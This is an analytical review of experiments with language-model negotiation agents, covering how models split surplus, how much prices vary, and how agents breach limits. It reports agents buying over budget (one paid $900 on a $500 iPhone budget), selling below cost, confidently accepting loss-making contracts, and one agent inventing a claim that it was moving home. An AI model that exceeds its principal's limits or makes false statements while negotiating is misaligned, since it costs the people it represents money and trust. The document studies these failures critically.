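| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% |

The average was about 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were in the same group in the regression, although their averages were more than 50 percentage points apart, so the difference between them counted as unexplained variation.

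The averages and standard deviations that Liang and Xu published imply that which model is used explains about 20% of the variation across all self-play deals, including loss-making ones. Patience explains about 10%, so by this measure the model matters more than patience, which is the reverse of the headline finding. However, most of the 20% comes from Qwen3-Max, and without it the figure would be around 7%. With all nine models included, model and patience together explain roughly 30% of the variation, so knowing both narrows the standard deviation by about 16%.

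The name also explains much more of the variation in some tiers than in others: about 57% among the flagships, 12% among the mid-tier models and less than 2% among the baseline models. The baseline models had fairly similar averages, and their deals varied the most, with a standard deviation of 44 points, compared with 30 for the flagships.

### Flagships from different companies

Liang and Xu then had the three flagship models bargain with each other. Each cell in the table shows the average share received by the buyer named in that row. Each of the six results for models from different companies comes from 240 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal. The diagonal repeats the self-play results.

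| Buyer | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini-3-Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against all three sellers and the worst seller against all three buyers. Its 91.4% in self-play came from a very strong buyer facing a very weak seller, which the self-play figure alone could not have shown.

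Qwen3-Max did better as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro against every seller they both faced, although Liang and Xu rank Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in these pairings. They base the ranking on each buyer's average against other companies' models, which was 66.7% for Gemini-3-Pro and about 60% for Qwen3-Max. Gemini-3-Pro's average is higher partly because it includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the easiest seller, which Qwen3-Max's own average excludes. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 were about equally good as sellers.

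The private notes suggest how some of these differences arose. Gemini-3-Pro reasoned explicitly about which side was more patient and claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its opening offers. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to just add a margin to its cost. It also settled after about 2.3 rounds, whereas the other two took more than four when they sold to it.

Sellers had the advantage in the Yale tournament, but in this study the buyer got more than half of the surplus in seven of the nine pairings. The games differ in several ways. For example, either side could open the negotiation in this one, and both agents knew the seller's exact cost. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that either role has an advantage in a new kind of negotiation.

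Among models from the same company, the more capable model did better in both roles. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3% from a GPT-5-mini seller, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% from a GPT-5.2 seller. Qwen3-Max's results as a seller show that this pattern does not hold across companies.

### How much deals vary within a pairing

Liang and Xu give no standard deviation across the 15 runs of a condition. Their appendices report the spread by tier and by patience setting, which mixes many models. However, their significance tests allow an estimate of how much deals vary within a pairing.

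In pairings of GPT-5.2 with Gemini-3-Pro, the buyer's average share differed by 11.3 points depending on which model was selling. The test statistic was 6.01, so the standard error of the difference was about 1.9 points. With 240 deals in each direction, that implies a standard deviation of about 21 points among individual deals. The same calculation gives 16 points for Gemini-3-Pro with Qwen3-Max and 26 for GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max.

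These figures still include variation from the four patience settings. In the cross-company negotiations, the buyer's average share ranged from 46.1% when the buyer was much less patient to 80.6% when the seller was much less patient. Removing the effect of patience leaves a standard deviation of at most about 17 percentage points, averaged over the six pairings, or about $7 for the bicycle. This remaining variation includes the effects of demand, who opened the negotiation, and chance, so the spread between repeated runs with the same settings should be a little smaller.

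On these estimates, the pairing and the patience setting together explain about half of the variation in cross-company deals, far more than the R² of 0.154 suggests. A designer who knows both can reduce the typical error from about 24 points to 17, but designers rarely know the other side's model or discount factor.

Some models are also more consistent than others. Another of the experiments compared negotiations with and without messages. Its effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 18 points for Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash and about 35 for GPT-5-mini, again with all four patience settings mixed together. Given the same information, a forecast for either Gemini model would therefore have been about twice as accurate as one for GPT-5-mini.

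### Taking away the messages

In that experiment Liang and Xu repeated all 2,160 self-play negotiations without messages, so the agents exchanged only numerical offers, acceptances and rejections. The buyer's overall average share rose only slightly, from 53.5% to 54.8%, but this average could hide effects of the messages on the split.

The results for individual models were different. GPT-5-mini's buyers rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 39.8% to 64.1%. Gemini-3-Flash's buyers fell from 51.4% to 45.9%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 53.9% to 50.2%. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. For the two smaller OpenAI models, the sellers apparently gained from being able to talk.

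The companies ranked in mostly the same order with numerical offers as with free text, so persuasive language alone can't explain their different splits. But a designer who measured GPT-5-mini on a free-text platform and then moved it to one with numerical offers would have been off by about 9 points on average.

The retail price also affected the split for some models. Doubling it to $120 tripled the margin on each unit. The buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 67.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 50.4% with GPT-5-mini, but stayed at around 40% with GPT-5.2. Letting GPT-5.2 reason longer before each reply made its negotiations shorter but had no clear effect on the split.

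### Choosing a discount factor

Unlike a person's patience, an agent's can be set by its designer, through the discount factor in the prompt. Two agents finish a round of bargaining in seconds, so this factor need not match how much the principal loses from delay. Liang and Xu therefore asked which discount factor would earn the principal the most if the opponent's stayed at 0.9.

When the principal's true discount factor was 0.9, giving the seller's agent that value worked best on average with all nine models, but giving it to the buyer's agent worked best with only four. With the other five, the buyer's agent earned more when its instructions made it less patient than its principal, which goes against the theory. GPT-4o-mini gained an average of $278 per negotiation from a discount factor of 0.7, and GPT-5-mini gained $234. Depending on the model, the improvement came from better terms,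 quicker agreement or fewer failed talks.

These gains are probably overestimates, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which favors settings that did well by chance. The advice also changed when the true discount factor was 0.7. Seven of the nine models then did better as sellers with the higher setting of 0.9, and the best setting for buyers depended on the model.

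A more basic limitation is that both agents always saw both discount factors, so changing one agent's patience also changed what its opponent knew. A real designer controls only one side's instructions, and the other side would have no reason to believe a stated discount factor even if it saw one. A patience instruction that only one agent sees could have a much smaller effect, but Liang and Xu did not test this.

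The study also included negotiations with no discount factors, which is closer to how firms write instructions. These took longer than the negotiations where both factors were 0.9, at 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, but the buyer's average share rose only from 51.5% to 54.1%. GPT-4o-mini was again the exception, going from 20.1% to 45.2%, while no other model moved by more than 7 points. For most models, then, telling both sides to be equally patient has much the same effect as not mentioning patience.

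### Contracts that lose money

A contract is a limit breach if it gives one side a negative expected profit. Any agent could check for this with the formulas in its prompt, but 138 of the 2,136 completed self-play deals were limit breaches.

The rate was 19.2% for the baseline models, 0.6% for the mid-tier models and 0.0% for the flagships. Nearly all the baseline cases came from GPT-4o-mini, with a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 20.0%. They are the only two of the nine models that don't reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the baseline model that does, had a rate of 2.9%. The two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, so the results don't show whether the other models' lower rates come from reasoning or from general progress.

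Buyers made 109 of the 138 errors. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30 and compare that with the payment, but a buyer has to work out expected revenue when demand is uncertain. In one case, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this left a small profit. The expected revenue was $2,160.63, so the buyer stood to lose $239.37. Even if all 40 units had sold at $60 each, it would only have broken even.

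Some sellers got the easier sum wrong. One seller, whose costs were $1,350, offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that the price covered its costs. Messages like these sound as confident as those in profitable deals, so a reader who doesn't do the arithmetic might not notice the error. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models.

The rate for a given model varied with the setup. With GPT-4o-mini, one side lost money in 54% of deals when both discount factors were 0.9, and in 42% when the instructions left out the discount factors. At the higher retail price, which left more room for error, the rate fell to 11.8%.

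The flagships' record of zero did not hold in every pairing. Qwen3-Max made no loss-making deals in 240 negotiations with itself, but three of its 480 sales to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro lost money for one side. Three cases are too few to show that those opponents caused the losses, since a model with a true rate of 1% would still have about a one in eleven chance of making no such deals in 240.

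## The consumer-purchase experiments: agents that exceed their budgets

A buyer in the Connecticut study had to estimate a contract's revenue under uncertain demand to notice that it was bad, whereas an agent shopping for a phone only has to compare the price with the budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably agents do this when trading ordinary consumer goods. All nine models sometimes bought above their budget and sometimes sold below cost.

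### 100 products and five budgets

The researchers collected 100 real products with their retail prices and had a language model estimate each product's wholesale cost, so the costs are plausible guesses rather than real sellers' figures. For example, the model estimated that a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 cost the seller $21,596, or 80% of the retail price.

The researchers gave the selling agent the retail price and the wholesale cost, and forbade it to sell below the wholesale cost. They gave the buying agent the retail price and a budget, which they set at five levels, from below the wholesale cost to above the retail price. The buying agent's instructions stated three times that it must not exceed the budget.

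The agents bargained in ordinary messages. One language model picked out the price in the seller's messages, and another judged whether the buyer's latest reply accepted the deal, rejected it or continued the talks, so only the buyer could close a deal. Some recorded breaches could be misreadings, for example if the second model mistook a buyer's interest in an offer for acceptance. Such misreadings could not occur in the Yale tournament, where offers were binding.

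Zhu and colleagues measured four things that can go wrong:

- The out-of-budget rate is the share of all negotiations that end in a deal above the buyer's budget.
- The out-of-wholesale rate is the share that end in a deal below the seller's cost.
- The overpayment rate is the share of completed deals in which the buyer pays more than the retail price.
- The deadlock rate is the share of negotiations that reach the maximum number of rounds with neither a deal nor a clear refusal.

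An agent breaches its limit when it buys above its budget or sells below its cost. A buyer can overpay without breaching its limit, and a deadlock breaches no limit because it produces no deal.

### Which agents broke their limits

The table gives each model's breach rates as buyer and as seller, averaged over all budgets.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
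| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

Models overspent only at the three budget levels below the retail price. If the five levels had equally many negotiations, the average rate of overspending at those three was about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.6% for o3. The models probably stayed within the higher budgets because doing so was easier, rather than because they were disciplined. A generous budget already covers an opening offer near the retail price, while a buyer with a small budget has to bring the price down or walk away.

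Low budgets also led sellers to sell at a loss. When the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, no price could both stay within the budget and cover the cost. Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of these negotiations, compared with an average of about 5% at the other four budget levels. o4-mini sold at a loss only at the lowest budget, where its rate works out to about 1.5%.

The three weakest models had the highest rates in both roles, but general ability doesn't predict the order of the other six. o3 exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. Zhu and colleagues also combined several results into one score for bargaining skill and another for all four kinds of failure, and across six models the two scores had a correlation of −0.67. Even if that figure is accurate, skill accounts for less than half of the variation in failures, and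 with only six models a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in seven.

In the shopping experiment, seven of the nine models breached their limits more often as buyers than as sellers. Sellers committed most of the breaches in the Yale tournament, nearly all of them against one strong buyer. The difference may arise because only the buyer could close a deal in the shopping experiment, so any mistake at that point was the buyer's. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that one role is safer.

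Even the loosest forecast, that the price will fall somewhere between the two limits, is wrong when an agent breaches its limit. A Qwen2.5-7B buyer exceeded its budget in nearly 12% of negotiations, averaged over the five budgets. The share among completed deals must have been higher, because the rate also counts negotiations that failed. A designer could widen the forecast range to allow for breaches, but couldn't work out from the limits how far to widen it.

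### The $900 iPhone

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes one case of overspending in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), its article about the study. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for about $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and accepted, committing the buyer to spend $400 over budget. The same proportional overspend on the bicycle would mean paying $180 with a $100 maximum.

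The agent paid $100 less than the list price. Zhu and colleagues measure a buyer's bargaining success by the discount from the retail price, which here was 10%. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents bargaining with each other averaged a discount of only 6.11%. A designer who monitored discounts would therefore have counted the iPhone purchase as better than average.

The agent may have judged offers against the list price instead of its budget. The budget appears in the instructions at the start, and a buyer that keeps it private has no reason to mention it again, while the seller keeps presenting offers as reductions from the list price. If the seller moves from $1,000 to $950 and then to $900, each step looks like progress towards paying as little as possible, even though both prices are over budget.

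One example can't establish this interpretation. The agent may instead have failed to check the price against the budget, or the judging model may have misread its reply. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures more generally to unstable decisions and imperfect instruction following. Researchers could test the interpretation directly by hiding the list price from some buyers and checking whether they overspend less often.

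A discount can also reduce a seller's profit by a much larger percentage than it reduces the price. GPT-3.5 sellers gave DeepSeek-R1 buyers an average discount of 17.35%, and the buyers paid 14% less in total than when DeepSeek-R1 sold to itself. That 14% is a loss of revenue, though Stanford HAI describes it as a loss of profit. The loss of profit would be much larger. For the Camry, a 6.11% discount leaves the seller a profit of about $3,750, and a 17.35% discount leaves about $715, which is 81% less. Weak buyers lost less than weak sellers did. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models paid only 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 itself did.

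### When a larger budget makes the price worse

The budget affected the price even when agents obeyed it. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it was affordable. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the most and least successful budget levels, or about $2,400 on the Camry. Some of this difference follows from the budgets themselves, since a buyer that obeys a budget below the retail price can complete a deal only at a discount.

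Some buyers paid more than the retail price. This happened mostly at high budgets, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did it. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked for the buyer's budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller quoted a price close to it. The buyer accepted without objecting that the advertised price was lower.

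Zhu and colleagues report that they told buyers not to disclose the budget unless strictly necessary. But the buyer instructions they print only forbid revealing "internal thoughts or strategy", and an agent might not count its budget as either.

In these cases the agents seem to have followed the budget instead of the list price, while the reverse may have happened with the iPhone. Perhaps agents follow whichever number the conversation focuses on, though this too is speculation. A designer who sets a high maximum as a safety margin, expecting it to matter only in unusual cases, may find that it raises the price of ordinary purchases. Breach rates would not show this increase, because the price stays within the buyer's limit.

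Deadlocks followed nearly the opposite pattern. They were most common among weak buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. In a typical deadlock, the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, instead of refusing and leaving, as it should have. The software eventually stopped these talks, so the principal lost computing time but didn't overspend.

### What counts as a violation

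Breach rates cover only completed deals. An agent also ignores its limit when it offers too much and gets no reply, but its principal loses nothing. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test that records such offers separately from deals and tracks several other kinds of error. The examples below are for a bicycle buyer with a $100 maximum.

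| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Going beyond one's own limit | The agent bids $105, or accepts an asking price of $105. |
| Price outside the permitted range | The rules cap all offers at $150, and the agent bids $160. |
| Invalid action | The agent accepts before the seller has made an offer. |
| Retracted concession | The agent bids $90 and then goes back to $85. |
| Unreadable output | The software can't find a valid decision in the reply. |

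TERMS-Bench classes the first three as critical. An unreadable reply also counts as an invalid action if the software can't recover a decision from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve leading models from spring 2026, plus GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Each model bargained 1,800 times, half as buyer and half as seller. The opponent was a program that followed fixed rules with some randomness and never went beyond its own limit. In a third of the negotiations, no price was within both sides' limits.

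The researchers published a breakdown of violations by type for ten of the models. In 18,000 negotiations, none of the ten named a price outside the permitted range, took an invalid action, retracted a concession or produced unreadable output. The only violations were offers or acceptances beyond the agent's own limit. The table shows the models with more than one such negotiation.

| Model | Negotiations with a violation, out of 1,800 | Rate when the range was empty | Deals when the range was empty, out of 600 |
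|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 37 | 6.2% | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 4.5% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24 | 4.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 1.8% | 0 |

Every violation in the table happened when the range was empty. As in the shopping experiment, agents broke their limits when no acceptable deal was available. Gemma 4 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had one violation each. The other seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, had none.

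The rate of completed deals beyond an agent's limit has fallen sharply since 2025. In the shopping experiment, it was between 0.3% and 12%, depending on the model and role. In TERMS-Bench, the thirteen models together made one deal in 7,800 negotiations where no price was within both agents' limits. Agents still made offers beyond their limits, but most of these failed because the opponent kept to its own limit, so an offer had to cross the whole gap between the two limits to succeed. TERMS-Bench doesn't measure purchases above the list price, so it can't show whether overpayment has become rarer.

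### Better models or an easier test

Some of the improvement comes from the test itself. In every round, the TERMS-Bench software showed the agent its limit and how much it would gain or lose by accepting the current offer, so the agent didn't have to remember its budget through a long conversation or do any subtraction.

GPT-4o-mini took part in both experiments, which gives a rough check. As a seller in the shopping experiment, it sold below cost in 1.79% of negotiations. At that rate it would have had about 16 violations in its 900 negotiations as a TERMS-Bench seller, but it had none. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the set-up. (It did far worse in the Connecticut study, where it had to work out expected profits.)

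GPT-4o-mini, which also had a clean record, correctly refused to continue in every negotiation with an empty range, but it failed to reach a deal in 48% of those where one was possible. The researchers compared the models with a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer. The program never broke its limit, completed 99.9% of the possible deals and gained 38.7% of the range on average. GPT-4o-mini gained 18.9%, counting failed talks as zero.

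In another version of TERMS-Bench, eleven of the models bargained over real Amazon products, with a market price shown for each. Again, they made no deals when the range was empty. This is some evidence that a visible market price doesn't by itself make newer models break their limits. But the limits here were close to the market price, whereas the iPhone buyer's budget was only half the list price, so these agents had less reason to break them.

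### Guessing the other side's limit

An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit can't be sure whether an acceptable deal exists. TERMS-Bench asked agents to estimate this limit as they bargained. Permitted prices spanned $100. The newer models in the detailed results were off by an average of $10.60 to $12.60, and GPT-4o-mini was off by an average of $21.50.

These errors are large relative to the bargaining range, which had a median width of only $24.60 when a deal was possible. Even the newer models were typically wrong by nearly half that width. For the bicycle, this would mean misjudging the seller's $60 minimum by $17 to $20.

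The agents also estimated how urgently the opponent wanted a deal and how aggressive it was, but none of the leading models' combined estimates improved over ten rounds. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best estimates that the offers and messages so far allowed, which closed only 1% of the gap between its gains and those of a computed near-ideal strategy. Telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and aggressiveness closed the whole gap. This model was therefore limited more by how little the offers and messages revealed than by how well it interpreted them.

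This uncertainty may help explain why many newer agents rarely end hopeless negotiations themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 7.5% of the negotiations with an empty range, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.7%. In the rest, the simulated opponent walked away. Kimi K2.6 refused in about half.

Talks that run to the round limit appear to have become much rarer. In the detailed TERMS-Bench results, no model reached the limit in more than about 0.1% of its talks. But the opponent in TERMS-Bench could walk away, while talks in the shopping experiment ended early only if the buyer accepted or refused. Two agents that each wait for the other to leave could still bargain until the software stops them.

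## Anthropic's office markets: real goods and personal instructions

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded things that the company's employees owned, following instructions based on an interview with each person. The market ran for a week in December 2025, and employees in the San Francisco office then handed over the goods. In the Yale, Connecticut and shopping experiments, nobody received the goods being traded, and the researchers wrote every agent's instructions.

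The same people offered the same goods in four separate markets at once, so we can estimate how much the price of one item varies between markets. We could not do this with data from the Yale tournament.

### Four markets from one set of interviews

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus whatever the person's agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent. Before the market opened, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions. The employees and the company therefore shared the job of designer, with the employees supplying the prices and the style and the company choosing the model.

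The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The software went through them in random order and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Agents had to find their own trading partners, and several buyers could compete for one item. No agent could check with its principal before agreeing.

In two of the markets, Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Employees could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but not C and D. Only the deals in Run A were real, and participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about all four markets.

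Each market had 575 items for sale, according to dgallitelli, a blogger who worked through the experiment's technical appendix. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets, 186 of them in Run A. The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05.

### What a better model was worth

Anthropic estimated the model's effect on price by comparing prices for the same item in different markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they are uncertain. The published significance tests imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers.

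A second comparison used 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. People also made about two more deals per market when they had Opus, a big difference given that the average participant in the mixed markets made only about five.

The table gives the average prices in the two mixed markets, as dgallitelli reports them.

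| Seller | Buyer | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

For the same item, the buyer's model changed the price by $2.45, about 12% of the average price. Opus sellers got 30% more on average from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers, and dgallitelli takes this as a sign that the stronger model was exploiting the weaker one, but the two averages cover different goods. Haiku buyers would have paid more on average if they happened to buy more expensive things, even if they bargained just as well as Opus buyers.

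Anthropic points out that even the same-item figures may be too high. People were assigned models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 comes from searching rather than bargaining. The advantage could be smaller on a platform that assigns each agent an opponent.

### The ruby and the folding bike

Anthropic illustrates the effect with two items. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and for $35 when it ran on Haiku. The same buyer bought a broken folding bike from the same owner for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku.

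These gaps of $30 and $27 are seven to eight times the average of $3.64. The items' higher prices explain only part of the difference. The average advantage is about 18% of the average price, and an increase of that size would have raised the ruby's price from $35 to about $41.

Much of the gap between the ruby's two sale prices was already present in the asking prices. The Opus agent asked $60, and several interested buyers then bid the price up. The Haiku agent, working from the same interview, asked $40 and came down to $35. Opus may generally ask for more than Haiku, but one pair of listings isn't enough to show that, because another Opus agent might have asked $45. The bidding also depended partly on luck, because the software called on agents in random order and at least two interested buyers had to get a turn while the ruby was still for sale.

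In the $65 bike sale, both agents ran on Opus. The buyer's agent advertised for a bike and said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for about $75 and admitted that the bike needed work. The buyer bid $55, the seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer agreed. If the buyer had first bid $45, splitting the difference would have led to $60, so a small change in one early message could have changed the price by $5, even with the same model on both sides.

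Each example compares one sale by Opus with one sale by Haiku, so it can't separate the effect of the model from chance. If ten Opus agents had each sold the ruby in a separate market, the spread of their prices would have shown how much of a $30 gap could arise by chance alone.

### How far prices moved between markets

Runs A and D come closest to such a repetition, since they had the same people, goods, instructions and model. Anthropic's main report does not compare individual item prices between them, but its totals and dgallitelli's table allow a rougher comparison. Of the 782 deals, 364 were in the mixed markets and 186 were in Run A, which leaves 232 for Run D. The average price works out to about $21.50 in Run A and $18.50 in Run D.

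The two all-Opus markets differed by 46 deals, while the average all-Opus market had only 27 more deals than the average mixed market. If deals were independent, a gap of 46 would arise by chance less than one time in forty. But deals in a market affect each other. For example, when an agent spends its budget early, the other sellers have one fewer buyer. Employees could watch Run A but not Run D, although it is hard to see how this would have affected agents that took no instructions during the week.

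The $3 difference in average price is weaker evidence because the two markets sold different selections of goods, and a few expensive items could account for the difference.

The 44 items sold by both models allow a better estimate for single items. The average gap of $3.64 and its significance test imply that the difference between an item's two prices had a standard deviation of about $9. If a designer had seen a Haiku agent sell an item for $20, the best simple forecast of the price with Opus in the other market would be $23.64, with a typical error of about $9. If the differences were normally distributed, the Opus price would be higher only about two times in three.

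This $9 includes more than run-to-run spread. The model's effect probably varied by item, and the buyer could be a different person with a different agent. A few expensive items may also have had a large influence on the figure. If the ruby was one of the 44, it alone accounts for about a fifth of the variance, and the prices of most cheap items presumably moved by much less than $9.

Whether an item sold at all also varied between markets. Only 161 items sold more than once. If each item could sell only once per market, these account for at most 644 of the 782 deals across the four markets, so at least 138 other items sold in exactly one market. Some of this variation comes from the Haiku agents in Runs B and C, but even with the interview, the model and the list of other participants, a seller's designer could not have been confident of a sale.

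### Asking prices and bargaining style

Participants gave very different instructions in their interviews. One wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Another wanted to come across as nice, not as a haggler, because the other traders were coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. By dgallitelli's account, they were about 41% of participants.

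Aggressive sellers got $6.04 more per item on average. However, they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, by about $26. To separate the two, Anthropic measured how far up each sale price fell between the owner's minimum and the asking price. By this measure, aggressive instructions made no clear difference. (Anthropic puts the remaining effect at $0.95, but it describes a calculation about fractions rather than prices, so it is unclear what the dollar figure means.)

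Suppose two people own similar bicycles and would each accept $60. One asks for $100 and the other for $120, and each owner's agent settles halfway between the minimum and the asking price. The first sells for $80 and the second for $90. The second owner gets $10 more, although neither agent bargained harder.

A high asking price can help forecast a high sale price regardless of why the two go together, even if the owner simply has better things to sell. But a designer deciding what to write needs to know why they do. If the high prices came from better goods, asking $26 more for an ordinary lamp might only leave it unsold.

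Aggressive instructions did not measurably help buyers. Buyers given them paid $0.56 more on average, a difference well within what chance could produce. The table compares the effects of the model and of aggressive instructions, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published tests.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Price the seller gets | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | +$6.04 ($0 to $12.10), before allowing for asking prices |
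| Price the buyer pays | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.40 to +$4.50) |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to +13.5) | +5.2 points (−8 to +18) |

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the instructions, and dgallitelli calls prompt writing a placebo in this setting. The intervals don't support such a strong claim, because they leave open that aggressive instructions could have saved buyers $3 per item, more than the estimated saving from an Opus buyer. The estimated effects of the model and the instructions on the chance of a sale are nearly equal, and neither is statistically significant.

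The figures for instructions are less precise than those for the model. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic had to compare different people selling different goods. To measure the model's effect, it could compare the same person's results under Opus and under Haiku. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension between its finding and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

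The agents could follow instructions about style. The bike buyer, for instance, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. His agent described wiping away a tear before it bid $55 and taking off its hat before it accepted $65. A designer who had read the interview could have predicted the tone of these messages much better than the price.

### What the participants noticed

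After the trading, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their overall sets of purchases and sales, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. With so few people, this result is consistent with anything from no preference to a fairly strong one for Opus.

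Participants in the survey saw their results from all four markets, though they didn't know which model had produced which. Baronchelli's explanation in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got, is therefore true of ordinary trade but not of this survey. A likelier explanation is that the results differed in more than price. Someone who got a bike in one market and a stack of books in another would be unlikely to rank them by a difference of $2.45.

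Complaints and satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to check a price forecast. If a firm switched to a weaker model and its agent began to overpay by a few dollars per item, the people it buys for might never mention it.

### A market among colleagues

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made their agents, and they were spending money the company had given them. They would also see each other again after the trading ended. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. In a more competitive market, aggressive instructions might earn more or might drive other agents away, and this experiment gives little basis for predicting which.

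Both models, Opus and Haiku, also came from one company and differ mainly in capability. Flagship models from different companies divided the surplus very differently in the Connecticut study, so we can't use the gap of two or three dollars to predict what would happen between Claude and a competitor's model. Anthropic also analysed its own experiment and, according to dgallitelli, did not register its analysis plan beforehand.

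### Deals that nobody would have forecast

In the earlier experiments, the researchers fixed the goods, and the agents settled the terms. In the office market, the agents also chose what to trade and with whom, and some of their choices were very strange.

One employee, Mikaela, told her agent that it could buy something for itself for under $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which the seller's agent had advertised as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", and the seller accepted. Anyone who had read Mikaela's instructions could have forecast the price to within a few dollars, but not what the agent would buy. The deal was real because it was made in Run A, and Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

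Another agent bought its principal exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had judged his taste so accurately. Anthropic's short interviews did not always bring out much detail, and the agent evidently didn't know he already had the snowboard. The purchase could still have been a good deal by the usual measures, such as surplus share, which are only as accurate as the reservation value used to calculate them. If he had said he would pay up to $80 for a snowboard and the agent got one for $50, his recorded gain would be $30, although a second identical board might be worth almost nothing to him.

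A third deal involved no money. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and another agent accepted after a long exchange. In one message, an agent apologized for replying late and said it had been busy moving to a new home. It had made this up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The two employees and the dog did spend the day together, so the false statement did no harm here. But false statements can also affect prices. If a seller's agent falsely said the folding bike had new brakes, the buyer might pay more and later blame the owner.

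### Books in six offices

In September 2026 Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals on a trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy, so the main outcome to forecast was who would get which book.

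Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's guess. The agent correctly identified which of two books its principal preferred for 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two of these books would still pick the one its principal liked less about four times in ten.

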